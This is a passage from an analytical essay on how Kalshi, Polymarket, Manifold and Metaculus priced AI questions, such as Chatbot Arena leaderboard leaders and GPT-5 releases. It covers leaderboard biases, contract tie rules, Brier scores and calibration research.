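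The researchers also found that some companies received far more data from the Arena than others. OpenAI's models had received an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% combined. When the researchers trained models on different mixtures of data, raising the Arena share from zero to 70% lifted the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A company could therefore raise its models' rankings by training them to suit Arena voters.

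Many of the study's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this. Their counts of private versions come from early 2025, after the 2024 contracts had closed. They suspect the practice began earlier, partly because Google took first place twice within eight days in November 2024, but that evidence is circumstantial.

The Arena's operators disputed the study, saying that every developer was free to submit more models, so heavier testing by one was not unfair to the rest, and that they had described pre-release testing publicly since March 2024. This is a better reply to the charge of favouritism than to the statistical point, because if every company published the best of twenty attempts, the contest would be fair but the scores would still be too high.

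Private testing also matters to traders because a developer's staff may know how a model scores before the public has heard of it. Kalshi's ban on insider trading applies here and extends to employees of the organisation that runs the leaderboard.

Outsiders could also manipulate the rankings. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers from Google and several universities found that an attacker could promote a favoured model or demote a rival with roughly a thousand votes if the site had no defences against bots. In early 2024 the whole site received only one or two thousand votes a day. The researchers tested the attack in an offline simulation and worked with the Arena's developers on countermeasures that make it much more expensive. Further protections, including logins and reCAPTCHA checks, were on the way. For most of 2024,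 Kalshi let a member risk up to $25,000 on a leaderboard contract, which gave traders a financial incentive to manipulate the vote.

Presentation can also sway honest voters. In August 2024 LMSYS introduced style control, which estimates how much an answer's length and formatting influence votes and adjusts the scores to correct for it. Later Kalshi markets, including those for the end of 2025 and March 2026, settle on the leaderboard without style control, so a company's model can rank first partly because it writes longer answers with more headings and lists.

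### Relative standing and absolute capability

Even with a perfect leaderboard, these contracts would measure only how companies' models compared with each other, not how fast AI was improving. If every company's models improved by the same amount in a year, the ranks and the gaps between scores would be the same as if none had improved. A rise in the price of Google's contract means that traders think Google is gaining on its rivals, which could happen during fast or slow progress, or because a rival delayed a launch. The title of the November contract called the gap between OpenAI and Google a "difference in capability", but a 20-point gap could separate two weak models or two strong ones.

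Contracts on reaching a set score come closer to measuring progress over time. Robinhood's *AI capability growth this year?* offered thresholds of 1500, 1550 and 1600 points for 2025. Older models give the scale some stability, so if a new model scores 100 points above last year's best, users should prefer its answers about 64% of the time. But the comparison weakens as the questions and voters change and old models leave the site. Singh and colleagues found that the operators had quietly retired 205 of the 243 public models, in many cases by cutting their share of votes almost to nothing. User preference also does not establish that an answer is correct, or that the model could finish a day's work on its own.

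## How did Kalshi's prices compare with Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket as signals of AI progress?

Kalshi, Manifold and Polymarket all ran markets on which company would have the best AI model at the end of 2024. Their prices could differ even if every trader agreed about the chances, because the three sites treated ties differently. On Kalshi, a tie between two companies meant neither won. Manifold's copy of the market, *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2024?*, followed Kalshi's result except that it paid half to each tied company. Polymarket paid on the highest Arena score, regardless of rank, according to the rules that Struct reproduces.

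Suppose everyone agrees that OpenAI has a 45% chance of being alone in first place and Google a 35% chance, with a 20% chance that they tie. Suppose also that Google would have the higher score in three quarters of the ties. The fair prices, in cents, are then:

| Platform | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | 45 | 35 |
| Manifold | 45 + 10 = 55 | 35 + 10 = 45 |
| Polymarket | 45 + 5 = 50 | 35 + 15 = 50 |

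Someone comparing the sites would find OpenAI ten points ahead of Google on two of them and level with it on Polymarket. The difference arose because Polymarket's contract had different rules, not because its traders had heard something about Google's next model.

Questions about releases and laws had the same problem. Kalshi's GPT-5 contract, unlike Polymarket's, required that exact name. Polymarket had one set of markets on when OpenAI would announce GPT-5 and another market, recorded in Struct's *Will OpenAI release GPT 5 in 2024*, on whether the public could use it. Kalshi's contract on AI legislation required a bill to become law. A question in a 2024 forecasting contest on Manifold and Metaculus required only that a member of Congress introduce one, according to a comment on *2024 ACX Predictions* (2024), a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Members of Congress introduce thousands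 of bills that never become law, so a high probability on the contest question would be consistent with a low one on Kalshi's.

### The forecasts that survive from 2024

Few dated forecasts from 2024 can be matched to Kalshi's contracts. The best-documented is Metaculus' *Will a Gemini model be ranked #1 overall on the LMSYS Chatbot* (2024), which was open on 16 and 17 September and concerned the ranking at the end of that month. Its 26 forecasters gave Gemini a 35% chance, and the answer was No. Their Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, is 0.35² = 0.1225. The question's settings included bots, so some of the 26 may not have been people.

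The main evidence on GPT-5 is an undated comment on Manifold's *Will Google mostly catch up to OpenAI in LLM quality* that cites a Manifold probability of 80% for a 2024 release. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 that year, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.64, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

Polymarket's traders may have been nearly as confident. Accrue's *GPT-5 not announced in 2024?* lists one trader with an average price of 26 cents on "not announced". If the trader paid that, the implied chance of an announcement in 2024 was at least 74% at some point.

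| Platform | Question | Forecast | Participation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Gemini first at the end of September | 35%, mid-September | 26 forecasters | 0.1225 |
| Manifold | GPT-5 released in 2024 | 80%, undated | Unknown | 0.64 |
| Polymarket | GPT-5 announced in 2024 | Perhaps 74% or more, undated | $1.4 million over four markets | About 0.55 at 74% |
| Kalshi | Top model, GPT-5 or GPT-4.5 | No published 2024 price | $19,128 on GPT-4.5 in the second quarter | None |

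Kalshi's row has no forecast because published accounts give no dated 2024 price for any of the three questions. Kubinec (2025), in *Prediction markets*, comes closest by describing the market on the top model at the end of 2025. When Kalshi opened that market in November 2024, traders broadly expected ChatGPT to win. The trades may still be recoverable, since researchers have downloaded Kalshi's transaction records back to 2021.

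Polymarket's final prices are still available, but they are of little use. By the last trades of December, a Yes share on GPT-5 cost a tenth of a cent, and anyone following the news could have made the same forecast.

These scores cannot be used to rank the platforms. The Metaculus forecast was made two weeks before the deadline, while the GPT-5 forecasts probably came months ahead. Even on identical questions, a handful of outcomes would be too few. If the true chance were always 35%, a platform that always gave 35% would have a Brier score better by 0.01 on average than one that always gave 45%. The difference on a single question would have a standard deviation of about 0.095, so it would take about 360 independent questions to detect the error with reasonable confidence. Kalshi had filed about thirty AI templates by November 2024.

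### What pulled the numbers away from the true chances

Kalshi's AI markets were small, but not unusually so for the exchange. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) report in *Makers or Takers* that the median contract attracted $8,982 in a sample that excluded the least-traded contracts. The GPT-4.5 market for the second quarter drew about twice that median, and the market on a Chinese model in the top ten drew about a quarter of it.

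Until April 2025, Kalshi charged a fee to the person who accepted an offer (the "taker") but not to the person who had posted it (the "maker"). A trader could therefore correct a price without paying the fee by posting an offer and waiting, at the risk that nobody would accept it. Tying up money until settlement cost the most on year-end contracts bought early in the year.

Polymarket charged no fees in September 2024 and had far more money in its markets than Kalshi, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024). Its presidential election market had reached $910 million, while Kalshi's biggest markets had about $2 million to $5 million each. Polymarket's market on whether GPT-5 would be publicly released in 2024 drew $733,000 from 2,783 traders.

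However, Polymarket barred Americans and blocked their internet addresses, as *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) noted. OpenAI, Anthropic and much of Google's AI work are based in the United States, so the ban kept out many of the people best placed to judge a rumour about a launch. The suspicious trades of 2025 suggest that some people with inside knowledge still traded there.

Anyone could take part on Manifold, but traders had a limited budget of play money. Mowshowitz argued that this pushed the prices of unlikely events too high, just as tying up real money does on an exchange. For that reason, when Manifold's market put the chance of a deadly clash between China and Taiwan at 5%, he entered 4% on Metaculus.

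Mowshowitz's record is some evidence that a good forecaster could beat Manifold's prices. He traded 42 contest markets in 2023 and made a profit on 30, after buying at an average initial price of about 58%. Luck alone would produce a record that good about one time in twenty, but he had the advantage of trading again as news came in.

Metaculus forecasters don't have to find a counterparty or tie up money, which removes one reason for long-range forecasts to drift. The platform combines individual forecasts into a median that gives recent ones more weight. Its weakness is that people forecast once and don't come back. When news breaks, a single trader can move a market price within minutes, but a Metaculus median moves only as forecasters return. This delay should matter little for a question open for two days and more for *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023), which drew 1,200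 forecasters over more than two years.

The platforms were also not independent. Manifold's market followed Kalshi's by design, and one commenter there pointed the others to "kalshi current standings", so similar prices on the two platforms may reflect only one opinion.

### Can calibration studies fill the gap?

A platform is well calibrated if events priced at 70 cents happen about 70% of the time. Researchers have tested this on a very large number of trades, but none of the studies below reports results for AI.

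Bürgi and colleagues examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, using prices from the last ten days before each market closed. Prices predicted outcomes fairly well and became more accurate as closing approached. But cheap contracts won too rarely, a pattern known as favourite–longshot bias, and people who bought at under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. For 2024, the average profit on a Yes contract in cents, before fees, was roughly

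−1.793 + 0.048 × price.

At a price of 10 cents, this gives a loss of 1.3 cents, so such contracts paid out about 8.7% of the time. At 90 cents, it gives a gain of 2.5 cents, or a payout rate of about 92.5%. An error of one to three points is costly for someone who buys long shots, but it hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether a new model is likely. It is also much smaller than the differences that tie rules could produce.

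The study has separate results for finance, weather, crypto, politics, entertainment and economics. AI contracts may be in the remaining "other" category, where the bias was among the strongest. The study cannot test whether a price in March was a good guide to December, because all its prices come from the last ten days.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, covers longer periods, with 353 million trades on 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts. Le estimated how far the odds implied by a price need stretching to match what happened. If *p* is the price and *q* the real frequency, then, leaving aside any general lean towards Yes or No,

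q / (1 − q) = (p / (1 − p))^b.

Prices are right on average when *b* is 1 and too close to 50% when it is above 1. On Kalshi, the average *b* was 0.99 in the final hour before closing and 1.32 when more than a month remained. At 1.32, a price of 80 cents corresponds to a real chance of about 86%, and 20 cents to about 14%.

This correction is hard to apply to AI prices because Le has no category for technology, and the figure for contracts more than a month from closing ranged from 0.96 in entertainment to 1.74 in sports. On Polymarket, technology launches fell into a miscellaneous group that Le left out of the comparison by subject. A forecaster could therefore read an AI price of 80 cents as a probability anywhere from 79% to 92%, depending on which subject they assume AI resembles.

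Sports data give another reason for caution. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) used 23 million Kalshi trades and found that prices were near-perfectly calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but departed sharply from calibration close to expiry. However, an AI release or leaderboard check usually doesn't produce the stream of public information that a football game does in its last minutes.

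Manifold says on its page *When will GPT 5 be released?* that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. This claim covers the whole site, where questions on AI are only one part.

### This year's models and the next decade's

Kalshi's 2024 contracts mostly concerned events within about a year. Metaculus and Manifold also took on AGI, which may be many years away. Money tied up in a position helps to explain the difference. If an event at the end of 2029 has an 85% chance and traders want a 4% annual return, then five years earlier a Yes contract is worth only

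0.85 / 1.04⁵ = $0.70,

unless the exchange pays interest on the position. Read as a probability, that price would be 15 points too low.

Kalshi's template on Ray Kurzweil's Turing-test prediction for 2029 was an exception. In the test, human judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. Kurzweil has a public bet on his prediction with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, and two other platforms have questions on that bet. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) drew 525 forecasters on Metaculus, and one copy of the page shows a probability of 85%. A copy of Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* shows 60%, from 63 traders. Neither copy is dated, so the 25-point gap may exist simply because the copies are from different months. No published 2024 price for Kalshi's version has been found.

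The platforms also summarise longer-range questions differently. Manifold's *AGI When?*, which is about a demanding version of the Turing test, shows an expected year of 2032, while a similar Metaculus question has a median of May 2029. Part of that gap could arise because Manifold displays a mean, and a few forecasts of 2045 or 2050 make the mean later without changing the median much.

Manifold also hosted looser questions that Kalshi could hardly have listed. In early January, its market on whether Google would "mostly catch up" with OpenAI in 2024 stood at 36%, while Mowshowitz's estimate was closer to 45%. The question addressed what people wanted to know about the AI race more directly than any leaderboard rank did, but it also required Google to take an unstated amount of ChatGPT's market share. 645 traders bet on it, and some asked in the comments what would count, with one saying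 the terms were too vague to bet much on.

### After 2024, more money

AI trading on Kalshi grew tenfold between the start of 2025 and late August, according to a *Wall Street Journal* figure that PYMNTS repeated. By then the market on the top model at the end of 2025 had a volume of $8.1 million, more than 400 times that of the GPT-4.5 market a year earlier. On 28 August, the leading prices were:

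| Company's model | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | 58% | 66% |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | 19% | 16% |
| xAI's Grok | 17% | 14% |

The tie rules could explain the gap for Gemini, because Kalshi still paid nobody when two companies tied, but they can't explain why Polymarket's prices for ChatGPT and Grok were each three points lower than Kalshi's. A company alone in first place has the highest score, so a win on Kalshi should also have been a win on Polymarket, provided that both exchanges used the same version of the leaderboard and the lead did not change in the two hours between their checks. Every Polymarket price should then have been at least as high as Kalshi's.

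In principle, a trader could have bought No on ChatGPT at Kalshi for 81 cents and Yes at Polymarket for 16, spending 97 cents for a payout of at least a dollar. Kalshi's fee would have taken about 1.1 cents, leaving a profit of roughly 2% over four months, which the gap between buying and selling prices could have eliminated. Americans also could not legally make the Polymarket trade. For these reasons the discrepancy could last, although a Kalshi spokesman told PYMNTS that the exchange's markets were "extremely efficient".

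Google finished the year on top with Gemini 3 Pro, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026). If that counts as Yes on both exchanges, the August prices score 0.18 for Kalshi and 0.12 for Polymarket, but this is only one outcome.

Kubinec recounts that Grok led Kalshi's market at 35% for two weeks in March, around the release of Grok 3, and that Gemini passed 91% only after Gemini 3 came out. Traders had favoured Gemini well before that release, so they showed some foresight, but the market's largest moves followed public launches.

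It is unclear whether higher trading volume made Kalshi's prices more accurate. Bürgi and colleagues sorted Kalshi contracts into five groups by volume and found the strongest bias in the lowest-volume group, but little difference among the other four.

By 2026, most of the money on this question was at Polymarket. DeFi Rate lists the results and volumes of the monthly markets, although the two exchanges count volume differently:

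| Month | Kalshi result | Kalshi volume | Polymarket result | Polymarket volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | $471,000 | Google | $36.3 million |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $3.2 million | Anthropic | $22.5 million |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | $56,000 | Anthropic | $22.3 million |
| October 2026 | No listed model | $97,000 | Google | $4.2 million |

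In these monthly markets, each Kalshi contract names a single model, while each Polymarket contract names a company. In July, September and October 2026, none of the models Kalshi had listed won. Adding up the prices of Kalshi's Claude contracts to estimate Anthropic's chances would have missed any Claude model Kalshi had not listed.

On 24 November 2026, Polymarket's prices implied a 97.25% chance that Google would finish the month at the top of the leaderboard. Three versions of Gemini 4 were near the top, with Carbon on 1,539 points, Argon on 1,528 and Neon on 1,523. If Argon had overtaken Carbon before the check, Polymarket's Google contract would still have paid, but a Kalshi trader who had bought Carbon would have lost.
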